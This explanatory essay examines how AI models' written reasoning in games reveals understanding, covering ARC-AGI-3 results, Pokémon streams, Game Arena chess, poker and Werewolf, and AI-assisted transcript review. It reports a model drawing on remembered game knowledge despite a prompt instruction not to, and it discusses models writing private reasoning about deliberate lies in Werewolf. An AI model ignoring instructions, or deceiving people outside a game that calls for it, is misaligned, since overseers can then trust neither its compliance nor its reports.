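On balance, a program is better evidence than prose that a model understood how a game works, provided that the program predicted frames before they appeared. The most convincing case is a program that correctly predicts the opening moves of a new level before the model has edited the program. Prose may be just as good as a program for showing that the model understood the goal, but the strongest evidence of that is the model going on to reach it. Astra's shorthand falls between prose and a program, because a note like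 "extend8 to3" can't be run but is specific enough that the game could show it to be wrong.

### ARC-AGI-3 in December 2026

By December, several models had nearly perfect scores. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. GPT-6.2's score means that it completed every level of all 55 semi-private games efficiently enough to earn full marks.

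The page has one score per model and doesn't label it by harness. When ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December, the standard-harness scores were much lower. Fable 5.2's 97.7% must be its adapter score, since the model scored 81.2% under the standard harness.

| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% | 29.7 |
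| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% | 37.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% | 47.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 with the adapter but trails by almost 11 points without it. This may be because Fable 5.2 writes better notes, as earlier Claude models seemed to. Its standard-harness games are probably the most useful replays to read, because it scored highest under that harness and its memory is entirely visible in the transcript.

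Smaller and cheaper models still fail often enough to make possible a study like the one ARC Prize did in May. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November.

Entries to the ARC-AGI-3 prize competition must run offline on limited hardware, which rules out the large hosted models. Tufa Labs, whose agent The Duck had won an early milestone prize, took first place with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Fox and colleagues won first place in the separate track for papers.

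These offline systems could provide the most complete records, since their makers run the models themselves and no provider withholds the reasoning. The entry in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open-weight model from the Qwen family on a single graphics card. Its agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The software also records the exact sequence of tokens the model produced and the probability of each one. Frieder built the recorder to help train the model, but a reader with its recordings could see the ideas the model considered and dropped, which Astra's published notes leave out.

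## Pokémon streams: watching one very long game

In February 2025, a year before ARC-AGI-3 launched, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet as it played Pokémon Red on Twitch, a live-video site. In this 1990s children's game, the player explores a region, trains a team of creatures to fight and collects eight badges before facing the final opponents. A run can last for months, so an early mistake can cause problems for far longer than it could in an ARC-AGI-3 puzzle.

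In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* (2025), Hershey said he wanted to understand how Claude handles very long tasks. He could have programmed a route for Claude, but that would only have tested whether it could follow instructions.

### How Claude Plays Pokémon worked

On each turn, the harness sent Claude a screenshot along with data read from the game's memory, such as its location, its money and the health of its team. An overlay marked the squares it could walk on. Claude wrote a paragraph or more of reasoning, then either pressed buttons or picked a square and had a navigation tool move there. The harness carried out the choice and took a new screenshot. Viewers could read the full reasoning beside the game, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came before Anthropic's switch to summarized reasoning.

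When the history grew too long, the harness replaced it with a summary Claude wrote. For longer-term memory, Claude kept notes on its progress, goals and inventory in a knowledge base that it could edit at any time. After each summary, a second copy of Claude checked these notes for contradictions and outdated information. The second copy worked from the text, so it could easily miss a mistake that was consistent with the rest of the notes.

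### Three days in Mt. Moon

Early in the game, the player has to get through Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels and a few opponents. On the stream's second run, Claude took 78 hours to get through it. Julian Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), written while the third run was stuck in the same cave, describes Claude edging along solid walls in search of exits and trying to talk to trainers it had already beaten. *Research Notes* (2025), by an anonymous programmer, gives a time of 69 hours, probably for the third run, which took a little under three days to get through the cave.

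Viewers had three main explanations. One was poor vision, since Claude often couldn't tell a door from a wall or one character from another, and another was poor memory. Bradshaw also blamed weak "executive function", the ability to set and manage goals, and saw Claude's habit of holding on to wrong beliefs as part of this. Hershey had noticed the same habit, and told Engadget that Claude would make a guess and then act on it for hours, although earlier models might have done so forever.

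These explanations are hard to tell apart by watching. A player who walks along the same wall for an hour may be unable to see that it is a wall, may have forgotten that they already checked it, or may be certain that it hides an exit. The reasoning text helps identify the last case, because Claude often wrote where it thought the exit was.

The second run got through Mt. Moon but ended after 35,000 actions, or about 140 hours by Bradshaw's estimate. Claude needed to talk to a character called Bill but never worked this out. It walked in circles, went back into the same buildings and complained that the game might be broken.

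Bradshaw judged Claude worse than a six-year-old and noted that an average person finishes the whole game in 26 hours. A commenter on the post objected that this figure comes from people who play a lot of games, and remembered being stuck in the first room at eight or nine. Players get out by standing on the carpet and pressing down, which many other children had also missed. The commenter suggested separating Claude's vision and memory problems from its executive function, which might then prove about as good as a person's. Bradshaw replied that people are much better at getting unstuck because they try new things.

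### Losing on purpose

When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the player "blacks out" and wakes up at the last Pokémon Center (a kind of hospital) they used. During the third run, Claude blacked out in Mt. Moon and woke up at the Pokémon Center outside the cave's entrance. Claude concluded that it was on the far side of the cave, recorded Mt. Moon as cleared, and deleted its notes on the route through.

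Claude reasoned sensibly from this false premise. If the Pokémon Center was beyond Mt. Moon, then blacking out had taken Claude past the cave, and being in the cave again meant it had gone backwards. Blacking out again would be a quick way back. Claude wrote a file called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy" and deliberately lost at least eight times in a row.

The strategy also seemed to work every time, because Claude woke up at the Pokémon Center as it expected. It would have woken up there whichever side of the mountain the building was on, so the result couldn't show that the premise was wrong. The location label may not have helped either, because the game uses the name Route 4 for the land on both sides. Claude could never find a path from the Pokémon Center to the next city, which was better evidence, but it concluded that it hadn't searched well enough. The critic, which was supposed to catch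 such errors, agreed that Claude had cleared the cave.

The text in the replay showed that Claude was losing battle after battle on purpose, and which belief had led it to do so. Without the text, viewers might have concluded that Claude was bad at fighting. Even with it, people described the episode very differently. The strategy was new, and Engadget listed it among Claude's "more novel solutions". But Claude was trying to reach the next city, and each blackout put it back at the start of the cave.

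People can misread the same event. A player quoted in the comments on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* recalled that as a child they reached Mt. Moon, lost their whole party, assumed the game was over and deleted the save file.

### Changing the harness to test the explanations

After the second run, Hershey's stream gained a new memory system with short-term and long-term files. A friend of Bradshaw's who watched a lot of the stream thought it improved Claude's navigation. But Claude deleted its Mt. Moon notes during the third run, and better storage is little help if Claude deletes the notes it needs. The times of 78 and 69 hours come from one run each, so they don't show whether the new system saved any time.

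*Research Notes* tested Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red with nearly the same harness, adding aids one at a time. If poor vision was the problem, for example, marking the walls should fix it.

| Suspected problem | Change to the harness | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Coloured squares showing where the player can and can't walk | Fewer attempts to walk through objects, but models still took open ground for buildings |
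| Vision | A map of obstacles from the game's memory instead of the screenshot | Models still couldn't draw a usable map |
| Memory | Permanent labels that the model can attach to places | Claude stopped forgetting where the Pokémon Center was, but a wrong label could mislead a model for hundreds of actions |
| Memory | Coloured boxes on squares already visited | Little effect until the prompt recommended a "depth-first search", a standard method for exploring mazes |
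| False beliefs | A label with the true location | Models argued that the label was wrong until the prompt sternly told them to trust it |
| False beliefs | A second model that gives hints | It often broke loops, but sometimes repeated the player's mistake |

The obstacle map is the most informative of these tests because it gave the models a correct layout, with no pixel art to interpret. They still drew maps that pointed the wrong way, so at least some of their trouble came from spatial reasoning rather than vision.

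o3 provides the best evidence that false beliefs were a separate problem. It seemed to keep track of its history better than the other two models, and this made some of its mistakes last longer. Early in the game, it recorded the position of three Poké Balls a couple of squares too far to the left. It then spent hundreds of actions searching the wrong part of the room, although the screen showed that they weren't there. If poor memory had been the cause, o3 should have got over the error sooner than Claude did. In fact, Claude 3.7 was the model most likely to stop and dismiss its earlier statements as nonsense.

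These runs were informal. The programmer changed the prompts along the way, had to format the inputs differently for each model, and reported impressions rather than counts. Every 2,000 steps cost about $30, so repeating each test many times would have been expensive.

Hu, whose replication of an Anthropic result is discussed below, saw something similar with a small model. The model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and relied on that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns. Hu then added a rule to the prompt that the model should treat its notes as guesses and test them again.

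### Did Gemini panic?

In March 2025, the independent developer Joel Zhang started a stream of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, which is almost the same game as Red. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes the stream and includes a paragraph headed "Agent Panic". When the team's health was low, the model's thoughts repeatedly returned to the need to heal or escape. Its reasoning also seemed to get worse, and for stretches it stopped using its route-finding tool.

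Google's report describes this effect as a "qualitatively observable degradation" and adds that viewers in the Twitch chat had noticed it often enough to point it out. Google didn't measure it, and the report doesn't count the episodes or compare the model's play in them with its play at other times. The report puts "panic" in quotation marks and says the model simulates it, so it makes no claim about feelings.

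The effect would be fairly easy to test from a full log. An analyst could compare how often Gemini used the route-finding tool when its team was weak and when it was healthy. The places compared would have to be equally difficult, because a team usually gets weak deep inside a dungeon, where navigation is hard anyway. The history may also be longer by then, and Gemini tended to repeat old actions once its history went well beyond 100,000 tokens, according to another observation that Google calls anecdotal.

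In the report's one experiment on vision, Zhang removed the screenshots for part of the game, and Gemini played about as well as before. It had been relying on text from the game's memory. So if Gemini wrote that it could "see" a door, viewers couldn't assume that it had recognised the door in the picture.

### How Claude eventually finished

Gemini completed Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, according to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026).

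The models in between revived the argument about vision. Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling a gym looking for a way in. To enter, it needed to cut down a tree that was often in plain view. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025) reports that Claude would walk past the tree while looking for an open path, then notice it minutes later on the way back. Claude left, spent more than 13,000 steps on other things, and found the tree almost at once when it returned. Poor vision can't fully explain this, since Claude could sometimes see the tree clearly.

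That post warned against taking phrases such as "ignores the tree" literally. It argued that Claude's attention mechanisms screen out what seems irrelevant before the decision-making parts of the model can use it, so Claude isn't choosing to ignore it. This is a reasonable guess, but a stream can't confirm it, because viewers see only the text and the moves.

Opus 4.6 got stuck in Victory Road, a late cave in which the player pushes boulders onto floor switches. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* says that the model couldn't see the switches and that Opus 4.7 got through because it could. A commenter who had followed the runs disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 had noticed the odd-looking switch tiles. It sometimes suggested in its text that a tile might be a switch, and it once saved a description of one, then deleted it while cleaning up its notes. More often it dismissed the tiles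 as decoration. If the commenter is right, the problem was mostly reasoning, and viewers could have learned this only from the model's text.

It is also unclear how much the new model contributed to the win. Hershey had added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving pictures, and he let the model press the A button several times in one step during menus and dialogue. He had also removed some help, including the critic. Nobody ran the earlier models on the new harness. The run's step count is also misleading, because Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of buttons. One commenter suspected it had needed more individual presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

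Luck may have played a part. Earlier Claude models often used a move called Dig to escape from caves when they were confused, which reset the puzzles inside. Opus 4.7 picked up the item that teaches Dig when none of its Pokémon could learn it, and later threw the item away to make room. One commenter thought not having Dig was a real advantage, while another thought the move would only have wasted time, because Claude's notes were good enough for it to solve the boulder puzzles again.

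### Playing from images, or from memory?

By the summer of 2026, models no longer needed data from the game's memory to win. GPT-5.6 Sol beat FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, using only images, on a stream called GPT_Plays_Pokemon. Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had also beaten FireRed with "a minimal, vision-only harness", but it did not publish the step count, cost or number of attempts.

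In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu (2026) tested the claim that Fable 5 can play from images. Hu wrote a harness of about 800 lines that gave Fable 5 one screenshot per turn and the model's own notes. Every 20 turns, the model replaced its history with a summary. Fable 5 won the first badge in a Chinese fan translation of FireRed after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The replication supports the claim but covers only the first of eight badges, because Hu stopped at 2,000 turns.

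Hu was ready to publish this as a success, then read the model's text from start to finish. At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and start a battle, and that it should then collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city. The parcel first came up in the game at turn 219. The prompt included an instruction not to rely on memory of Pokémon.

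Like the colour code in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning, this is strong evidence of prior knowledge, and the published log shows exactly when the model wrote it. Hu's other examples are a little weaker. In one, the model identifies an opponent in its thinking as a trainer "from Route 3 in FireRed" and tries to recall his team. Anthropic returned only a summary of that thinking, so the wording may not be Fable 5's, whereas the passage about the parcel is in Fable 5's own notes.

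For comparison, Hu gave Fable 5 another official game, Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese and with the same harness. The model spent 763 turns on it, with three fresh starts, and never got past the first route. Hu concluded that the model plays well where it remembers the game in detail. That may be right, but the games also have different maps, and one awkward row of ledges could have stopped a model that remembered everything else. The model correctly inferred that it could jump down the ledges but not climb back up.

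Hu has since tried two more games. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu reports that the model progressed faster in Sapphire than in FireRed and seemed to remember Sapphire's region just as completely. The second game, described in *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), is a better test of how the model plays without memory of the game. It is a fan-made game from January 2026 that Hu considers essentially absent from the training data.

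Because Pokémon is famous, a model that correctly predicts the next screen may have read a walkthrough, whereas in an ARC-AGI-3 game it has probably worked out a rule. Remembered facts can also mislead the model. While playing Pokémon Blue, Gemini spent many hours looking for Tea, an item that players must give to a thirsty guard in FireRed but that doesn't exist in Blue. For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to play as if it had never seen the game. Google thinks this prevented some such mistakes but may also have deprived the model of useful knowledge.

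An accident in Zhang's stream came closer to a fair test of reasoning. On a road where the slope keeps pushing the player south, Gemini reached a square that it could leave only by pressing buttons faster than the harness allowed. A person with a Game Boy can't get trapped there, so no guide would cover it. After four hours of failed attempts, Gemini thought of using Fly, a move for travelling between towns, and escaped. It must have known what Fly does, but it had to work out for itself that the move would help here.

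### One run and a changing harness

Full runs are so long that developers usually complete only one per model, often with changes along the way. Zhang built the harness live during Gemini's first run. When Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road and was making slow progress on the other two, he added a specialised helper for them. A second run with the finished harness took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first. But it also used a newer version of the model and a different prompt, so the speedup can't be attributed to the harness alone.

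As of late 2025, nobody had compared the main companies' models over a full game on the same harness. Each of the main developers had free access to only one company's models, and paying for the others would have cost too much. A harness can also account for much of a model's progress. In September 2026, a developer said that Jev, a decision model that isn't a language model, had beaten Pokémon Red in under a week. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev picked from a list of choices and that Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck.

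Conclusions from a single run can also depend on when someone stops watching. In December 2025, when Opus 4.5 had taken almost 49,000 steps, *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* praised the model for breaking out of loops faster than earlier models. At the time, Opus 4.5 was stuck in the Silph Co. office building, which took it just over 50,000 steps in total, compared with 29,000 for everything before it. A mansion later in the game took another 112,000. The praise was fair when the post came out, since the model had been quicker in the early areas, but it didn't hold for the rest of the game. Two months later, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* (2026) noted that later events had made many of the post's conclusions out of date.

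### What the audience remembers

Most of what people know about these streams comes from fans who wrote down the memorable parts. *Research Notes* ends with a list of what it calls "derp anecdotes", including Claude's days of searching for a ship and its belief that the game's memory had the wrong building for Claude's location. These stories show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody makes a similar list of the hours Claude spent on routine play, such as buying potions in a shop.

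Retelling can also introduce errors. Bradshaw's post originally quoted the claim that someone had beaten Pokémon by pressing buttons at random, which made Claude look worse than chance. Bradshaw later added a correction because those attempts had involved some human direction or cheating. Enthusiasm can make accounts too favorable. One regular viewer who updated the forecasting site Metaculus on Claude's progress in 2025 later accepted part of the blame for forecasts that were far too optimistic.

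A complete log lets readers count ordinary turns as well as striking ones. Hu published one for the FireRed run, with the model's text and all 2,000 frames. Someone would have to go through hundreds of hours of video to make the same count for the Twitch streams.

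## Chess, poker and Werewolf: games in which written claims can be checked

When a model playing Pokémon wrote that a tile was only decoration, viewers could check this only against their own knowledge of the game. A chess program can check almost any statement about a position, and in a card game everyone can be shown the hidden cards once a hand is over. Google's Kaggle Game Arena began with chess in August 2025 and added poker and Werewolf, a party game about finding the liars in a group, in February 2026.

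The platform opened with a three-day knockout between eight models, in which OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. Chess.com's preview, *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), said viewers would see the models' "reasoning" behind each move. The knockout didn't decide the rankings. The organisers, quoted by Chessdom, said they ran most games behind the scenes, with more than 40 matches for each pair of models.

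### What text Game Arena publishes

The platform's technical report, *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), came with a public dataset of whole games. The dataset contains a log of every action, the models' outputs and "reasoning traces where available". The report doesn't say which models' traces are complete. The team used the providers' public interfaces, so for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, readers can see the replies and at most a summary of the private reasoning.

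The replies contain more explanation than many ARC-AGI-3 replies because the prompts require it. The chess prompt instructs the model to reason step by step before giving its final answer. The poker prompt requires an explanation in terms of standard poker ideas, because models often gave no strategic reasons in pilot runs. In Werewolf, the model fills in one field for private reasoning and another for what it says or does in public. If a model reasons privately before it replies, it may have chosen its move before writing any of this text.

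The replay viewer's Reasoning Panel shows the text beside the board. One mode displays the stored text a word fragment at a time, which could give viewers the impression that they are watching the model think.

Google said at the launch that such text offers a glimpse of a model's "strategic thought process". In the February update, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) wrote that the "thoughts" of the Gemini 3 models reveal strategic reasoning about piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. But these terms are common in chess books, and a model can use them even when it has misread the position. It is more informative to check the model's claims against the position, for example whether a king it calls safe is actually safe.

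### One chess turn, checked line by line

Two kinds of program can check what a model writes about a chess game. A rules checker tracks the exact position, so it can check claims about where pieces stand, what they attack and which moves are legal. An engine such as Stockfish searches ahead and estimates who is winning. The estimate is usually very good, but it is certain only when the engine finds a forced checkmate.

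Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print a prompt that a model received near the end of a game, but not the model's reply, so the position below is real but the reply is invented. Lowercase letters are Black's pieces (king, rook and pawn), the capital K is White's king, and it is Black's turn.

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . p . . . r . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . k . K
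2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

| Statement in the invented reply | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "My king is on f3, my rook on f5 and my pawn on b5" | True | The position shows it |
| "White has only a king" | True | The position shows it |
| "My king covers g2, g3 and g4" | True | All three squares touch f3 |
| "Moving the rook to h5 gives check" | True | Nothing stands between h5 and h3 |
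| "White can then escape to h2" | False | The rook attacks the whole column, so h2 is not a legal square |
| "If I push the pawn, White's king can't catch it" | True | The pawn needs three more moves, and the king is too far away |
| "Pushing the pawn is the quickest way to win" | False | The rook move to h5 is checkmate |

The invented model pushes its pawn to b4. An engine would report that the move is legal and still wins, but misses a checkmate in one move. The missed checkmate is visible on the board, but only the text shows that the model considered the right move and why it rejected it. The model thought White's king protected the square behind it by blocking the attack, forgetting that the king would no longer block the attack once it moved.

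If the model had written the same false sentence about h2 but played the rook to h5 anyway, as a harmless check, it would have won with a perfect move, and the mistake would have been visible only in the text.

Engine scores alone can miss this kind of error. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, in *LLM CHESS*, a 2025 study, graded moves with a formula from the chess site Lichess. It turns the engine's evaluation $c$, in hundredths of a pawn, into a percentage chance of winning:

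$$W = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

A move is a blunder if it lowers $W$ by at least 30 points, a mistake if it lowers it by at least 20, and an inaccuracy if it lowers it by at least 10. A lead of ten pawns ($c = 1000$) gives a $W$ of 97.5%. Black's lead is at least that large after the pawn push, so the misunderstanding behind the move lowers $W$ by at most 2.5 points, too little to count even as an inaccuracy.

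True statements don't show that the language model worked them out, either. Queen, a Princeton model from October 2026, explains its chess moves in words and plays at a rating of 2697, which is grandmaster strength. But it contains a network taken from a chess engine. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), the language model rated 514 without that network and lost all 32 of its games. The network also reads the board for the language model, so 514 may understate how well the language model could play if it received the position another way. Still, most of Queen's playing strength clearly comes from the engine network.

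### Two studies from 2025, and the rankings since

Kolasani and colleagues tested more than 50 models, mostly against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. On each turn, the model could retrieve the board, retrieve a list of legal moves, or make a move. It got no history of the game. Models trained to reason won 45.4% of their games on average, while the others won 0.7%.

The losses are weak evidence about the models' chess strategy. The models without reasoning training lost 71.9% of their games by failing to give a valid instruction in time, and only 2.8% by checkmate. The format also affected reasoning models. The score of o4-mini at low effort rose by more than 20 points when the researchers supplied the board and the legal moves automatically, so that it only had to choose a move. Someone watching replays of the original games would have underestimated how well that model could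 play chess.

o3 at medium effort won every game against the random player. Against a real engine, o3 at low effort reached a rating of only about 758, on a scale matched to human players on Chess.com.

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had 13 models play more than 800 games. They also separately tested three skills that a full game combines: knowing the rules, choosing a move, and solving puzzles that need several correct moves in a row. No model beat Maia-1100, a program designed to play like an average amateur, and some lost to an opponent that chose moves at random. The models differed most on the puzzles: o3 solved 55.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came next with 14.0%. Maia solved 74.6%.

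Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared models available in February 2026, so all these scores are now out of date. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the chess table with 1325 points, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 1297, o3 with 1009 and GPT-5.2 with 933. The scale sets the weakest model to zero, so these aren't human ratings, but the gaps between models can be converted into expected results. Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 392 points implies that it would score about 91% against GPT-5.2.

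By late April, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led a different chess leaderboard with 1869 points, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Models were weaker at finding the single best move in a given position. Epoch AI (2025) reported in December that no frontier model had reached 40% on its chess puzzles. GPT-6 Astra, the Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after these results and probably play better.

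### What an illegal move proves

Game Arena's chess prompt contains the current position and all the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If the model gives an illegal move, the harness returns only a message that the move was not legal and prompts the model again. After four failed attempts, the model loses. The report calls each retry a "rethink". The Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 rethinks per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten.

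An illegal move does not necessarily mean that a model has a false picture of the board. But The Spectator's *LLM chess*, which annotates a game from the 2025 final, suggests that models repeat openings they have read, and that their later errors expose a deficient "mental model" of the world. Game Arena's figures fit the claim about openings. In games with many rethinks, only about 10% to 20% of the rethinks came in the first half of the game.

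The second half is harder to establish, because an illegal move can have several causes. The model may track the position incorrectly, or track it correctly but apply the wrong rule. It may temporarily fail to account for its king being in check, which the Game Arena team saw often. It may also choose a legal move but write it down incorrectly. Game Arena forgives small notation errors, such as a missing check sign, but counts both badly formatted answers and illegal moves as rethinks.

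ChessArena's tests help distinguish these causes. In one, the model had to name the piece on a given square and list that piece's legal moves. In another, it was shown the board and had to choose a move. In a "blindfold" version of this second test, it was given only the moves played so far and had to work out the position itself. The figures below all come from runs in which the model was not given a list of legal moves.

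| Model | Named the piece correctly | Chose a legal move, board shown | Chose a legal move, blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.5% | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 71.6% | 72.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 best supports the objection that illegal moves are often slips. It named every piece correctly and listed legal moves almost perfectly, yet chose an illegal move in more than a sixth of positions. It could evidently read the board and apply the rules when asked about one piece. It may have lost track of the position while working through moves several steps ahead, or reached the limit Liu and colleagues set on the length of its replies.

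In the blindfold test, DeepSeek-R1 had to reconstruct the board, and its share of legal moves fell by almost half. The researchers found it attempting the reconstruction in its replies, so many of the extra illegal moves probably came from a false picture of the board.

Legal moves are also weak evidence of reasoning. GPT-4.1 chose them about as often when it wasn't shown the board as when it was. But Liu and colleagues read its replies from the blindfold condition and found that it mostly responded to the last move and seemed to be guessing. Its choices were also worse without the board, with the share among Stockfish's top three falling from 29.3% to 20.2%.

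A model may also know the rules of a game and still make illegal moves when it plays. In *AutoHarness* (2026), a language model writes its own code to reject invalid actions in games. If the code works, the model knew the rules well enough to state them exactly.

A single illegal move is weak evidence about how a model represents the board, but the text beside it can make the evidence much stronger. If the model writes that its knight on c3 will capture, but it lost that knight ten moves ago, it has the position wrong. If it describes the position correctly and then names the wrong square in its final answer, the error is probably a slip. The harness gives no hint about what was wrong with the move, so a model that repeats it on the retry probably treats it as legal. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also look for board positions there.

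### Poker: scoring beliefs about hidden cards

In ordinary poker, a player who folds usually keeps their cards secret. Game Arena shows both models' cards after every hand, including hands that end in a fold, so readers can check the models' claims about those hands too.

The technical report includes one complete hand. GPT-5 mini held two tens, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 held a queen and a four. The first three shared cards were a queen, a seven and a six, which gave Claude a pair of queens. GPT-5 mini would have won with 103 of the 990 possible pairs of final cards, a chance of about 10%. After the last card, Claude bet 10 chips into a pot of 20. GPT-5 mini called and lost.

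Suppose GPT-5 mini had written before calling that it needed to win 25% of the time to break even. That would be correct, because it had to pay 10 chips for a chance at a final pot of 40. Suppose it had also written that it was 40% likely to have the better hand. Claude's queens wouldn't make this false, because GPT-5 mini couldn't see them, and 40% may have been a sensible estimate over all the hands Claude might have bet this way.

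Beliefs like this have to be scored in bulk. If the model gives a probability $p_i$ of winning hand $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 when it holds the winning cards and 0 when it doesn't, its average error over $n$ hands is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

This is the Brier score, and lower is better. A reader can also collect all the hands in which a model gave itself about a 40% chance of holding the better cards, and check whether it held them in about 40% of those hands. Game Arena's dataset of 900,000 hands is large enough for this, but the check only works for hands where the models wrote down numbers.

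Claims about the opponent are easier to check. Each session lasts 100 hands, and the model receives a full record of every earlier hand. If the model writes that its opponent folds too often, a reader can count the opponent's folds up to that point. The models' habits differed a lot. When the other player opened with a raise, Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded 43.8% of the time and GPT-5.2 folded 7.6% of the time.

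If a model gives two illegal actions in a row, the harness acts for it, folding if there is a bet to call and checking otherwise. A baffling fold with a strong hand could therefore come from a formatting error rather than a decision.

Luck also makes single hands a poor guide to skill. Game Arena has each pair of models play 20,000 hands, and deals every sequence twice with the seats swapped so that both models get the same cards. GPT-5.2 came first, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best at chess, lost money overall. *Poker Arena* (2026) used only 1,000 hands and graded seven models on nine abilities. Claude won the most chips but ranked fifth on average ability, while Grok ranked first on ability and second on chips. Chips and ability scores may measure different things, but with so few hands, chance could also explain some of the difference between the rankings.

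### Werewolf: private reasoning against public speech

Werewolf has eight players. Two are secretly Werewolves, who know each other and choose someone to eliminate each night. The other six try to identify them by day through discussion and a vote. They include the Seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and the Doctor, who can protect one player. Models play every role, so playing well sometimes requires lying.

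The harness records every event and who could see it, so a reader can reconstruct what each player knew at any moment and separate lies from mistakes. If Player 5 is a Werewolf, a villager who calls Player 5 innocent is mistaken, but a fellow Werewolf who says the same thing is contradicting information received from the harness. The fellow Werewolf may also give the purpose of the lie in the private field, such as protecting a partner by turning suspicion on Player 2.

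Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a separate Werewolf benchmark that also pairs public statements with private thoughts. Foaster's claim that this lets it "explicitly identify" a model's "true intentions" is too strong. The other players can't see the private thoughts, but the model still writes them on request and may have settled on its plan beforehand. They are good evidence that a model had the true fact in view when it said something false, but weaker evidence of why it did so.

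Foaster also asks players, before and after each daytime message, how they intend to vote. If three players switch their intended votes to the same person straight after a message, the message probably persuaded them. This is a better test of persuasion than judging how convincing the message sounds.

Votes alone are of limited use. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried several vote-based measures, and the models scored almost alike on them. Models tended to settle on one target during the discussion and then vote together, partly to avoid attracting attention. A model might write privately that Player 3 is a Werewolf and still vote with the group against Player 6, which looks contradictory but could be good play.

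The harness can also cause contradictions. When the history grows too long, the harness keeps only the latest 75%, and the dropped part can include the model's own earlier reasoning. A player that denies on the third day something it said on the first may be lying, or may no longer have the first day in its context. Readers need to check what the harness kept before calling the denial a lie.

Under the usual Werewolf rules, the Seer could reveal itself at once and the Doctor could protect it every night, so the Werewolves had little chance to deceive anyone. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview playing all eight roles, the villagers won 73.4% of 500 games. The team then changed the rules, for example by barring the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row, and the villagers' win rate fell to 56.7%.

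Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did badly as the Seer. The report suggests that they struggled to share what they had learned without drawing suspicion. It bases this explanation on win rates, but a reader could test it directly by checking the game records for whether the Seer announced its findings and whether the other players then named the Seer as a suspect in their private reasoning.

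## Using AI to read thousands of transcripts

A person can check in a few minutes whether the Seer announced its findings in one Werewolf game, but people can check only a tiny share of the games that models play. By May 2026, ARC Prize had counted more than a million plays of its ARC-AGI-3 games. Spending ten minutes on each would take one person about 80 years of full-time work. Some games would take much longer, since a hundred frames contain 409,600 cells, plus whatever the model writes.

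Researchers use language models to read many of the transcripts, as ARC Prize did with coding agents in its May study. The models can be very accurate when looking for something specific, such as a refusal. They are much worse at finding the move that caused a loss, which is often what people want to learn from a replay. Most of the accuracy figures come from coding, web-browsing and customer-service tasks rather than games, but those transcripts have the same basic parts as game transcripts.

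### From a vague question to a label

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure. Many of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Their example uses cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of text. Scores were lower than they expected, and they wanted to know whether the test was faulty.

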